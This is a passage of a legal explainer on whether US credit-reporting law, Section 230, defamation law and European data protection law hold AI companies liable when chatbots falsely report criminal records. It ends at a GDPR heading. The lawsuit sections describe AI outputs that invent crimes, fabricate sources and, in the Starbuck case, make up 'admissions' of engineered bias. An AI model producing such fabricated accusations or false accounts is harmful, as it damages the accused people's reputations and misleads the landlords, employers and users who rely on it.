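| Total | 100,000 | 900,000 | 1,000,000 |

The chatbot would answer correctly for 97.1% of the people, so its developer could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy. But of the 89,000 answers that reported a conviction, 9,000, or about one in ten, would be false.

The general formula for the false share of those answers is

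(1 − p)f ÷ [(1 − p)f + ps]

where p is the share of people with a conviction, f is the false-positive rate and s is the share of real convictions found. The result depends heavily on who people ask about. If only 2% of them had a conviction, 38% of the reported convictions would be false, even though the chatbot itself had not changed.

Finding more of the real convictions would do very little to reduce the share of reported convictions that are false. If the chatbot in the original example found every real conviction, 8% of the convictions it reported would still be false. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower that share to about 1%. A chatbot might achieve this by declining to answer whenever it could not tell two people apart, though it would also miss some real convictions.

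A disproportionate share of the 9,000 false answers would probably be about people with common names, like the first Daniel Reyes.

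## Does the Fair Credit Reporting Act cover a chatbot?

The FCRA's accuracy clause, which requires reasonable procedures, applies only to consumer reporting agencies, and a general chatbot fits that definition poorly. A chatbot provider that confuses the two men named Daniel Reyes therefore probably won't have to pay damages under the FCRA, though a screening company that makes the same mistake may. No court appears to have decided whether the clause covers general chatbots. The argument for coverage is much stronger when a company sells AI specifically for vetting tenants or job applicants, and a pending lawsuit against Eightfold AI, which makes hiring software, may test that argument.

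### The two definitions

Two definitions in GovInfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the official text of the statute, determine which businesses the FCRA covers.

A consumer report is a communication by a consumer reporting agency of information bearing on a person's credit, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". The information must also be used, expected to be used or collected at least partly to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose the FCRA covers, such as renting a home.

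A consumer reporting agency is a person or company that regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers "for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties". It must do so for fees or dues, or as a nonprofit cooperative.

The Act's definitions are circular because a consumer report must come from a consumer reporting agency, and an agency is a business that supplies consumer reports. In practice, courts and regulators look at what the business does and what it expects its customers to do with the results.

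| Test | Screening company | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Does it assemble or evaluate information on people? | Yes, from courts and databases | Arguably, when it combines web pages into an answer about someone |
| Does it do this regularly and for fees? | Yes | It sells subscriptions, but many users pay nothing |
| Is its purpose to supply reports on people? | Yes | It answers questions on any subject |
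| Do customers use the results to judge eligibility? | Yes | Some do |

The form of a chatbot's answer would not exclude it from the FCRA, because a consumer report can be "any written, oral, or other communication". Its content could also fit the definition, since a burglary conviction plainly bears on a person's character. A company that keeps no files on people might still be covered, because the FCRA treats some resellers as consumer reporting agencies even though they merge data from other agencies' databases and keep none of their own.

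It is less certain that a chatbot provider meets the fee test. A landlord with a free account pays the provider nothing, although the FCRA does not explicitly require the person who requests a report to be the one who pays. The main obstacle to coverage is purpose, which companies were disputing long before chatbots existed.

### When a disclaimer is not enough

People-search sites usually tell customers not to use their reports for hiring or renting, and argue that this keeps them outside the FCRA. The FTC has rejected that argument when a company marketed its reports for those uses anyway. In 2012, the people-search site Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed its profiles to recruiters and human resources departments. Spokeo had changed its terms in 2010 to ban such uses, but the FTC alleged that it did nothing to make sure existing customers stopped.

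The FTC took the same view of Filiquarian, whose smartphone apps searched state criminal records. Filiquarian suggested the apps to people who were hiring but warned in a disclaimer that the searches did not comply with the FCRA. The FTC's 2013 blog post on the subject was titled, in part, "Just saying you're not a consumer reporting agency isn't enough".

In 2023, the people-search sites TruthFinder and Instant Checkmate agreed to pay $5.8 million to settle FTC charges. The FTC alleged that they were consumer reporting agencies despite their disclaimers, and that they had no reasonable procedures for ensuring accuracy. It also accused them of telling customers that someone might have a criminal record when the sites had found only a traffic ticket. Because the companies settled, no court ruled on the FTC's reading of the Act's definitions.

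A company that enforces its own restrictions on use has a better defense. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a Georgia state agency had rejected a job applicant after a Thomson Reuters database wrongly listed a theft conviction. The Second Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters. National Law Review's *AI and Other Decision-Making Tools* (2024) explains that a vendor is not a consumer reporting agency if it does not intend its reports to serve as consumer reports. Thomson Reuters had made customers agree not to use the database for hiring, reminded them when they logged in, and watched for misuse.

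The two lines of cases are reasonably consistent. Spokeo and Thomson Reuters both had a written ban, but Spokeo had sought the customers its ban excluded. A chatbot provider's terms of use would therefore count for more if the provider also acted on them.

### Who does the assembling, the tool or its user?

Software makers argue instead that their customers do the assembling and evaluating. In the leading case, *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association*, decided by the Ninth Circuit in 2019, a couple wanted to refinance their home. Their lenders used software from Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages, to check whether the company would buy the new loan. The couple had previously sold a house for less than they owed on it, which is called a short sale, and the software wrongly treated that sale as a foreclosure.

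The Ninth Circuit held that Fannie Mae was not a consumer reporting agency because the lenders evaluated the couple, using Fannie Mae's software as a tool. Even if Fannie Mae had evaluated them itself, the court reasoned, its purpose was to buy loans, not to supply reports.

This reasoning helps a chatbot provider most when the landlord uploads a background report and asks for a summary. The landlord has supplied the facts, as the lenders did when they ordered the Zabriskies' credit reports. It helps less when the landlord types only the name "Daniel Reyes", because the chatbot then chooses the sources, decides which pages are about the same man, and may add facts from model memory. Even then, the second part of the ruling would protect the provider if the provider's purpose was something other than reporting on people.

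The CFPB tried to limit the software defense in October 2024 with a circular, a document that tells enforcement agencies how it reads the law. Cooley's *CFPB Says FCRA May Govern Background Report Providers and Users* describes two ways in which the CFPB thought a software company could become a consumer reporting agency:

- The company gathers information on people in order to develop software that produces reports for employers. This could include collecting data to train an algorithm that scores workers.
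- The software itself assembles or evaluates information about a worker in order to supply a report.

In older guidance, the FTC treated companies that sell software for compiling credit information as outside the definition of a consumer reporting agency. In a footnote, the CFPB called that guidance "inapplicable to many of the kinds of technology used today". The CFPB accepted that not every business that assembles or evaluates data is a consumer reporting agency.

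The CFPB withdrew the circular in 2025, but private plaintiffs are already pursuing the same theory, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Even on its broadest reading, the circular did not clearly cover a general chatbot. A chatbot's training data includes information about people, but the developer did not collect that information to produce assessments for employers.

### Section 230 and the company's own words

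A provider that met the FCRA's definitions might still try to rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that shields websites from being held liable as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. National Law Review's *Online Public Records Aggregators Not Protected from FCRA Suit by Section 230* (2022) gives the example of a social media site, which can host a user's video without being responsible for its content.

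In *Henderson v. Source for Public Data*, a company that sold criminal records online claimed protection under Section 230. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fourth Circuit rules Communications Decency Act did not protect data aggregator* (2022) explains that Public Data bought and collected court filings and other public records, then assembled them into reports that employers could buy on its website. The plaintiffs accused it of breaking several FCRA rules, including the accuracy clause. The trial court dismissed all their claims, citing Section 230. The CFPB, the FTC and North Carolina's justice department urged the Fourth Circuit to reverse, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB, FTC, North Carolina DOJ file amicus brief with Fourth Circuit* (2021).

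In November 2022, the Fourth Circuit reversed a ruling that Section 230 barred the plaintiffs' claims against Public Data, giving different reasons for different claims. Some claims concerned duties such as giving people a copy of their own file. A company can break that duty even if everything it publishes is true, so the court held that those claims did not treat Public Data as a publisher.

The accuracy claims depended on what Public Data had published, so the court asked who had created the faulty content. Bloomberg Law's *PublicData.com Faces Liability Over Its Online Credit Reports* (2022) recounts the plaintiffs' allegation that the company condensed criminal records and wrote its own summaries of them. The plaintiffs also said the company didn't look for errors, disclaimed responsibility for them and refused to correct them. The court reasoned that if the summaries made the reports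 misleading, Public Data had contributed to the problem and could not blame the courts that supplied the records.

Suppose Public Data had sold a report on the first Daniel Reyes. Section 230 might have protected it from a claim about an error it had copied from the docket. But if the docket showed "theft, dismissed" and the company's summary showed only "theft", the company itself would have introduced the omission.

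Morrison Foerster's *Fourth Circuit Addresses Whether the CDA Bars Fair Credit Reporting Act Claims* describes *Henderson* as the first appeals court decision on whether Section 230 blocks FCRA claims against background report sites. The decision binds only federal courts in the Fourth Circuit. The judges had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and they did not decide whether Public Data was a consumer reporting agency.

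Law professor Goldman (2022) called the opinion "terrible" in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230*. He argued that it seemed to overwrite core parts of *Zeran v. AOL*, the Fourth Circuit's 1997 decision that gave websites broad protection for what their users post. His concern for sites that host other people's writing is reasonable, because nearly all of them sort, shorten or rearrange it.

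A chatbot provider is in a weaker position than those sites because it would have to argue that a sentence its own model wrote is someone else's information. That argument is plausible for an exact quotation from a linked page, but much less so for a paragraph that turns two news stories into one criminal history. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content, but the Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

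Even if a provider lost this protection, a plaintiff suing under the FCRA would still have to show that the provider was a consumer reporting agency.

### The lawsuit against Eightfold

Two California job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued the AI company Eightfold on January 20, 2026, and are trying to show that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers it. Eightfold's software predicts how well each applicant suits a particular job and gives them a Match Score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. Employers can use the scores to rank applicants.

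According to the *Kistler et al v. Eightfold AI Inc.* complaint, Kistler has about 19 years of experience in product and project management. On December 17, 2025, she applied for two senior product manager jobs at PayPal, through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address, and got no interview. The plaintiffs allege that Eightfold builds profiles of applicants from their résumés, employers' records and outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, and that it also uses social media profiles, location data and internet tracking. Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software labels some applicants "team player" or "introvert".

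The plaintiffs argue that these profiles and scores are consumer reports. If so, the FCRA required Eightfold to obtain certain promises from employers before giving them the reports, and applicants should have had a chance to see the reports and dispute mistakes. The plaintiffs say none of this happened. They do not need to prove that any score was wrong or that the software discriminated against anyone.

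In April 2026, after the case reached federal court, Eightfold moved to dismiss it. The company says it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). In July, it added that it does not compile dossiers from outside sources or sell reports. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) quotes its argument that the FCRA "does not cover every party or software that touches consumer information".

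Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on August 4. She had not ruled when the law firm Epstein Becker Green published *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) about a month later, and she does not appear to have ruled by early December.

At this stage, the judge has to assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so Eightfold's denial that it gathers outside data may matter more later in the case. *Zabriskie* is likely to matter immediately, because it binds federal courts in California. Eightfold can compare its software to Fannie Mae's. The plaintiffs can answer that Fannie Mae wanted to buy loans, whereas Eightfold's business is assessing people for employers.

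Lawyers who have written about the case see arguments for both sides. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) suggests that a court could treat the software as part of the employer's own decision-making if most of the data comes from the employer. But it notes that the FCRA has sometimes covered predictions about job applicants, and that using an algorithm to make them does not exempt them. Fox Rothschild thinks the plaintiffs' argument gets stronger as a tool moves from organizing facts, such as job titles and dates, to judging a person's qualities.

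That last distinction would matter less for legal histories, because a list of convictions bears on character without any score or prediction. A victory for the plaintiffs would warn companies that sell AI summaries of criminal records that they could be liable too, but it would settle little about general chatbots. Purpose is the hardest element to prove against a chatbot provider, and it is much easier to prove against Eightfold, which sells its product to employers for hiring.

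### Four people with a question about Daniel Reyes

The answer depends on who is asking, what product they use and where the information comes from.

| User | Possible consumer reporting agency | Does the FCRA apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A curious neighbor with a general chatbot | The chatbot provider | Almost certainly not |
| An employer running a model on its own files | The company that supplies the software | Usually not |
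| A vendor selling AI vetting to landlords | The vendor | Probably, if it gathers outside records |
| A landlord with a general chatbot | The chatbot provider | Probably not, though the question is open |

The neighbor is not deciding whether Reyes gets a loan, a job or a home, and the provider did not collect the information for such decisions. A false answer could still seriously harm Reyes, but he would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

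An employer that asks a model to summarize its own personnel files is not supplying reports to anyone else. The FCRA also excludes reports that contain only information about dealings between the person and whoever makes the report. National Law Review gives the example of software that turns a company's sales figures into reports on its salespeople. The exclusion depends on the word "solely", so a summary that adds a criminal record from the web would not qualify. The employer would still be making the summary for its own use, but the company that supplied the record might have duties under the FCRA.

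The employer's files may also include a background report from a screening company. The FCRA's notice rules still apply when the employer uses that report to reject someone. But if the model's summary reports a dismissed charge as a conviction, the accuracy clause does not clearly cover the mistake. The screening company's report was correct, and neither the employer nor the model's developer is likely to be a consumer reporting agency.

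A vendor that searches court records and news stories, combines them into a summary and sells it to landlords meets every test. It could not easily use the *Zabriskie* defense, since it gathers the facts itself and sells reports on people. Using a language model to write the reports would not change this. The developer that rents the model to the vendor is closer to Fannie Mae, unless the model adds facts about applicants from its training data.

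State law may also apply to the vendor. As Fox Rothschild explains, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act covers information about someone's character or reputation that a company obtains "through any means", whereas the FCRA's category of investigative reports requires interviews with people who know the person. An individual who wins under the California law can recover at least $10,000, compared with $100 to $1,000 in statutory damages under the FCRA.

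The hardest case is the landlord who uses a general chatbot. The landlord is using the answer to decide whether to rent to Reyes, which satisfies the test of use. Whether the provider is a consumer reporting agency depends mostly on its purpose, and its usage policy is part of the evidence of that purpose.

In 2025, OpenAI's terms barred people from using output about a person to make decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, including those about jobs and housing. Google's December 2024 policy barred automated decisions that could seriously harm people's rights in those areas unless a human supervised them. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed some hiring and housing uses but required human review in products for consumers. An outright ban helps a provider argue, as Thomson Reuters did, that it does not intend to supply consumer reports. A policy that allows such uses under supervision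 is weaker evidence of that intent, because the provider evidently expects some customers to use its product this way.

The best argument for coverage is that Congress wrote the FCRA's definitions broadly, with computers in mind. The Eightfold plaintiffs quote a warning in Congress in 1970 that a person's life could end up as "impersonal 'blips'" in "a stolid and unthinking machine". A chatbot can also receive more information about its user's purpose than most people-search sites do. The landlord may type, "I'm renting out an apartment. Does this applicant have a criminal record?" If the chatbot then searches for Reyes and reports a burglary conviction, the provider can hardly claim that nobody could have expected the answer to affect his application. If the provider bans such uses but the chatbot answers even when users state them openly, the ban starts to resemble Spokeo's.

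The best argument against coverage is that the FCRA regulates a particular business that general chatbots are not in. A consumer reporting agency may supply reports only for purposes the FCRA permits, and it must take reasonable steps to check who its customers are and what they want the reports for. If every answer about a named person were a consumer report, a provider would have to vet users before discussing anyone's past and refuse those without a permitted purpose, such as a curious neighbor. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that legislators, not courts, should decide whether to extend the statute to AI developers.

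Under the Act's current wording, the argument against covering a general chatbot is stronger, because the definition depends on why a company assembles information as well as on what a customer does with it. That argument is weakest when a landlord states the purpose in the question. A court could treat that answer as a consumer report without treating every other answer as one, but it would still have to find that the provider regularly supplies such reports.

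If the provider is not a consumer reporting agency, the FCRA's notice rules also do not apply to a landlord who relies on its chatbot. The landlord could reject Reyes because of the chatbot's answer without mentioning it, whereas a landlord who rejects him because of a screening company's report has to tell him so and name the company.

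## When is an AI company liable for falsely saying someone committed a crime?

If the FCRA does not cover general chatbots, people whom a chatbot falsely accuses of a crime have to rely mainly on defamation law, which lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. An AI company is at greatest risk of liability when its product keeps repeating a false accusation to others after someone has told the company about it. The law is still unsettled. In Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, the law professor Eugene Volokh counted nine such American lawsuits by mid-2026. No US court had awarded damages over a chatbot's false statement by October 2025, according to PPC Land's *Activist Sues Google Over AI Generated False Claims in Second Tech Lawsuit*, and none appears to have done so since.

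### The elements of defamation

Suppose a chatbot tells the landlord that the first Daniel Reyes has a burglary conviction. State law governs defamation, so the details vary, but Reyes would generally have to show that:

- the statement was false and would damage his reputation
- the company communicated it to someone other than him, which lawyers call publication
- the reader would understand that it was about him
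- the company was at fault
- the statement harmed him, unless state law presumes harm

A statement is published once one person other than its subject reads it, so Reyes would have no claim if he typed in his own name and nobody else saw the answer. Delaware presumes harm for certain kinds of damaging statements, traditionally including accusations of serious crime. Tennessee always requires proof of injury, which can include emotional distress, as the Delaware Superior Court noted in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026).

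The fault Reyes must prove depends on whether he is a public figure. A private person usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the company did not take reasonable care to get the facts right. A public figure has to prove actual malice, meaning that the company knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term has nothing to do with spite. The Supreme Court set this standard in 1964 to protect debate about public affairs, and the proof must be "clear and convincing". Carelessness is not enough, because courts look for signs that the defendant really doubted the statement. Some people count as public figures only on the subject in dispute.

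This test is hard to apply to a language model. A reporter who calls Reyes a burglar believes it, doubts it or knows it is false, but no employee of an AI company reads a chatbot's sentence before the landlord does. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains that the malice must be the company's rather than the program's, so the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. Plaintiffs therefore look for evidence that someone at the company had already heard about the falsehood when the chatbot repeated it.

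### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts a radio show about gun rights. In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl gave ChatGPT a link and asked it to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, according to the ABA Journal, a magazine for lawyers. After more questions, it told Riehl that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from the foundation as its chief financial officer. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes, notes that Walters had never held that job and that the lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within about 90 minutes that the story was false and never published it.

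In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia let the case go ahead. Its *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint* gave no detailed reasons. After both sides gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial on May 19, 2025. She gave several independent reasons, which *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes at length.

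Cason held that ChatGPT's answer was not defamatory because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. Riehl had seen several warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes and knew from experience that it invented things. He also knew that the lawsuit was newer than the model's training data, and he did not actually believe the answer.

Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product it knew would invent facts. Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every mistake "no matter the care it took". To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he offered none. OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were "industry-leading". Cason also classed Walters as a public figure, at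 least on this subject (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025), and found no actual malice.

Finally, Walters admitted that the answer had caused him no actual damages. He also could not get punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Quinn Emanuel's memo *Defamation in the AI Era* describes the grounds of Cason's ruling as narrow. Someone who lost an apartment because a landlord believed a chatbot's false statement would have a much stronger case on harm and on how a reader understood the answer. The ruling does not bind other courts, and 報新聞 had found no report of an appeal by mid-November 2026. But Cason's reasoning on negligence could still help AI companies when private people sue them. Eric Goldman's blog points out that OpenAI is so large that it essentially sets the industry standard, which means comparing it with the industry will usually favor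 it.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker from Tennessee, settled a lawsuit against Meta in August 2025 and became an adviser to the company. Meta's chatbot had linked him to the January 6, 2021 Capitol riot. That October, he sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI products made between August 14 and October 17. One was that he had been convicted of assault in 2001, and another was that he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Starbuck says that Google's AI made up all 22 statements and invented sources for its claims. Google has not argued that any of the statements is true.

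Starbuck had been complaining to Google since December 2023, when he posted on X about false statements by Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. A Google employee contacted him, but two months later she wrote that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Starbuck then sent two letters, on July 31 and August 12, 2025, which reached Google's legal department. When he sued, a Google spokesperson said the claims mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had "addressed in 2023", according to PPC Land.

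On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams refused to dismiss Starbuck's case against Google. In Delaware, a complaint survives a motion to dismiss if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with Volokh, describes this standard as unusually permissive. Google argued that Starbuck had not adequately alleged publication, actual malice or harm. It did not base its motion on Section 230, and it accepted for purposes of the motion that an AI's output can be defamatory.

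The two letters are Starbuck's best evidence of actual malice. Adams thought it possible that they identified the same false statements and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, and that those people did nothing. The court had no copies of the letters, so the judge did not know what they said.

Starbuck's other evidence is much weaker. He says Google's AI admitted that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives disliked. Google objected that he was relying on the AI's confession while calling it a habitual liar. The judge called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before seeing evidence, and *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) singles it out as a new way to try to prove actual malice. A language model does not normally have access to other users'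 conversations or its makers' motives, so it probably made up both admissions too. The Volokh Conspiracy considers such admissions a distraction.

Starbuck can now demand evidence from Google, including evidence of what happened to his letters. Surviving a motion to dismiss is a poor predictor of who will win, since Walters also survived one before he lost.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's lawsuit has passed a somewhat harder test, because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not just possible. Keene, an author, describes himself as a former FBI operative. The television series *Black Bird* dramatizes his attempt to get a confession from a suspected serial killer in prison. According to Bot Mutiny, he alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. The AI may have confused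 him with the man he was investigating, though no court has found this.

Keene says he complained to Google twice in late May 2025 and again after June 27. He also says Google privately apologized for an "unknown error" by its AI. In September 2026, federal judge Thomas Durkin in Chicago let part of the case proceed. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, who has to prove actual malice.

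Keene's amended complaint, filed October 14, says the false statements continued. An overview from June 2026 again said he had received a life sentence, and one from September said he had received ten years in 1996 for a marijuana and weapons conspiracy. The complaint denies that Keene ever faced a weapons charge. An answer that is right about one offense can still defame someone by adding a false one. The complaint seeks at least $2.5 million on its first page and "$250.000.000" further on, apparently meaning $250 million.

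In another case against Google, the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric is suing over an AI Overview that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in January 2026 because Google had moved it to federal court too late. News reports mentioned no later ruling as of mid-November.

### The Munich injunction

In Germany, by contrast, a regional court in Munich ordered Google on May 28, 2026, to stop making certain false claims in its AI Overviews. The plaintiffs were two publishing companies, so the case did not concern anyone's criminal record. When users searched for either company's name with the word "scam", the overview said the company was known for dubious business practices. According to *Google Found Responsible for AI Generated Search Results*, the AI had confused the publishers with other companies suspected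 of fraud.

The court treated the overview as Google's own statement. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the judges gave weight to Google's sole control over the system and to the overview making connections that none of the linked pages made. German courts give ordinary search engines some protection because people need them to use the internet, but the Munich judges thought people could manage without AI Overviews. They also saw that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked pages had not made the accusations. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* describes a Utah man who faces the same difficulty. He is suing Google over accusations of sex crimes that he says appeared only in the AI Overview.

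Google could have to pay up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. The order is preliminary, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that Google plans to appeal. A Frankfurt court had accepted in September 2025 that Google could be liable for a false overview, but found that the overview in that case was not false when read in full.

The German case differs from the American cases partly in what the plaintiffs wanted. In this proceeding, the publishers sought an order to stop Google from repeating falsehoods, not damages, and German law does not require proof of negligence or malice for such an order. In Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, Volokh expects much of the analysis to be similar under US law but a temporary injunction to be harder to get. The court's reasoning about whether an overview is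 Google's own statement does not depend on the plaintiffs being companies, so a person falsely accused of a crime by Google's AI could probably use it too.

### Does a disclaimer protect the company?

Google argued in Keene's case that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking AI Overviews as fact, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). Eric Goldman's blog observes that lawsuits of this kind would be pointless if a general warning were always enough.

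*Walters* does not go that far. Cason relied on repeated warnings that one experienced user had definitely seen, along with several other signs that the answer was unreliable. Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers because nobody had yet shown their wording or which users saw them. Durkin likewise found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had appeared.

The Munich judges knew that the overviews carried an AI label, but the label did not change their decision. They reasoned that a summary looks like a complete answer, so someone who glances at it has no particular reason to check the links. Most people use a search engine more like that reader than like Riehl.

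Readers of a general warning learn that some answers are wrong but not which ones. The landlord may suspect that the burglary conviction is a mistake and still choose another applicant to be safe. A more useful warning would state that two men named Daniel Reyes were born in the same year and that the chatbot could not determine which one had the conviction. This would describe the evidence accurately and would be similar to the clearly labeled name match that the Eleventh Circuit allowed in *Erickson*, although a landlord might still assume the worst.

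Disclaimers can also count as evidence that a company took care. Writing for AEI, a think tank, Calvert argues that *Walters* encourages AI companies to be open about their products' problems. The case may also encourage them to rely on disclaimers, which are much cheaper than preventing errors. A general warning that a chatbot makes mistakes is no defense against a plaintiff who reported a specific mistake to the company and then saw it repeated.

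### What changes once the company knows?

A public figure can most realistically prove actual malice by showing that the company had been notified of the false statement. In Reason, Volokh argues that an AI company could be liable if it learns that its software regularly produces a specific false statement about someone and does not take prompt and reasonable steps to stop it. He thinks a private person could also recover proven losses by showing that the company designed its product negligently.

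Lawyers for the Munich publishers gave Google written notice on February 2, 2026. Google replied that the address could not process complaints, so they resubmitted the complaint through the online form Google pointed them to. A search on February 10 still produced a similar overview. The court said Google had been given a chance to act and had not taken it.

American plaintiffs will have to prove more than that the company received a letter. Google argued that Starbuck's letters went to lawyers, not to the engineers responsible for its AI. Adams would not assume that the legal department had no responsibility for the AI, but Starbuck will eventually have to show that the people responsible for it knew.

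Starbuck may also have to show that people at Google knew about the specific statements he is suing over. A language model can invent a new crime each time someone asks. He dates the shooting story to October, so his August letter could have warned Google about it only if the AI had already been generating it. A court might instead treat his letters as notice that the AI keeps inventing crimes about him. That would protect him better, but it would require Google to prevent accusations nobody had yet seen, which is harder than blocking one known sentence.

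How long a company is allowed to take to fix the problem could also matter. The first of the 22 statements appeared two days after Starbuck's second letter, and the last appeared more than nine weeks after it. Google has a reasonable excuse for the first but a much weaker one for the last, depending on what its engineers could have done in that time.

Notice also matters under the FCRA, as in *Henson*, but Greg Henson could read his own credit report. Daniel Reyes cannot see what a chatbot tells his landlord, so he may have no chance to complain until he has lost the apartment. Public figures are more likely to hear about false answers because more people look them up.

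### Who has to read or believe the answer?

The Georgia and Delaware courts treated readers' beliefs differently. In *Walters*, the Georgia court gave heavy weight to the fact that Riehl did not believe the answer, which hurt the plaintiff's case. Under Delaware law, the plaintiff need only prove that a reader would understand the statement as damaging, not that anyone believed it. Walters would have met this requirement more easily in Delaware, though he would still have had trouble proving fault.

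Plaintiffs also have to prove that someone else received the false answer. A screenshot of Starbuck's conversation proves only what the AI told him, and another user asking the same question may get a different answer. Starbuck says that two strangers approached him about things they had read on Google's AI, and that one of them believed he had joined the Capitol riot. His lawyer acknowledged in court that Starbuck would probably have to find these people to testify. Keene's amended complaint avoids some of this difficulty by naming people who allegedly saw the same or similar results.

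Courts presume that people have read an article in a widely circulated newspaper. Adams cited *Fernandez v. RentGrow* for that rule, although Fernandez had difficulty with his own claim because nobody seemed to have read the alert about him. An AI Overview that appears whenever someone searches for a name is fairly similar to a newspaper article. An answer in a private chat is more like a letter, so the plaintiff has to find someone who read it. The company's logs could show whether anyone did, if it has kept them.

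The landlord would be an obvious witness for Reyes, if he was willing to say why he rejected Reyes. According to Quinn Emanuel, Wolf River Electric says that customers canceled contracts after the false overview appeared, so those customers are potential witnesses too. Its case may be a better test than *Walters* of what happens when readers believe an AI's accusation and act on it.

### What defamation law leaves out

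Defamation law does little for the first Daniel Reyes if the chatbot tells the landlord that police arrested him for theft in 2016 but leaves out the dismissal, because the statement is true. Reyes could argue that it falsely implies he was guilty, particularly if the landlord had asked whether he had a criminal record. But in *Martin*, the Second Circuit rejected a similar argument about news stories. Plaintiffs in the two newest lawsuits on Volokh's list allege that AI mischaracterized real material rather than inventing accusations, so courts may soon give more guidance on misleading summaries.

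Defamation law also offers no remedy for the opposite error. If the applicant is the second Daniel Reyes and the chatbot reports no criminal record, the answer is false but does not hurt his reputation. Defamation law does not give people a right to see what a chatbot says about them, or a procedure for correcting it without a lawsuit. The FCRA gives people both against a screening company.

| | Defamation: private person | Defamation: public figure | FCRA accuracy clause |
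|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Lack of reasonable care | Knowing falsehood or reckless disregard | Unreasonable procedures |
| Strength of proof | More likely than not | Clear and convincing | More likely than not |
| True but misleading statements | Only if they imply something false | Only if they imply something false | Covered if misleading enough to cause harm |
| Fame of the person | Lowers the standard of fault | Raises the standard of fault | Makes no difference |

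Negligence in defamation looks much like the FCRA's reasonable procedures standard, but courts have applied the two differently. Walters lost partly because he offered no evidence of what a careful AI company would have done, while David Smith won his FCRA case against LexisNexis without detailed evidence of that kind. One reason is that the precaution in *Smith*, asking for a middle name, was obvious, whereas most jurors would not know how to stop a language model from inventing an embezzlement claim.

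Reyes's complaint about the burglary conviction is closer to Smith's, because the chatbot mixed up two real people. He could also point to a simple precaution, the one-sentence reminder about shared names that Wang and Song tested. An expert could use their results to show a jury what a careful developer might have tried.

The FCRA and defamation law also define the highest level of fault differently. Under the FCRA, a company that takes an obvious and unjustifiably high risk can owe punitive damages, as First Advantage did. In a defamation case that requires actual malice, someone responsible must have known or suspected that the statement was false, so an obvious risk of confusing one person with another is not enough by itself.

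Reyes might not need to prove actual malice, even to recover more than his proven losses. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit reporting agency had falsely told five subscribers that a contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The Supreme Court allowed presumed and punitive damages without proof of actual malice because the report did not involve a matter of public concern. A chatbot's answer to one landlord about one rental applicant resembles that report, although a court might decide that a criminal record concerns the public more than a contractor's finances do.

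## What does European data protection law require?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company what data it holds about them and have mistakes corrected or deleted without suing first. It has applied in the EU since 2018 and also covers Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning any information relating to an identifiable living person. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how to use the data.

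Unlike the FCRA, the GDPR applies whether or not anyone uses the information to choose a tenant or an employee. It exempts purely personal activities, such as a curious neighbor asking a chatbot about Daniel Reyes, but that exemption does not cover the company that runs the chatbot.

### The four main provisions

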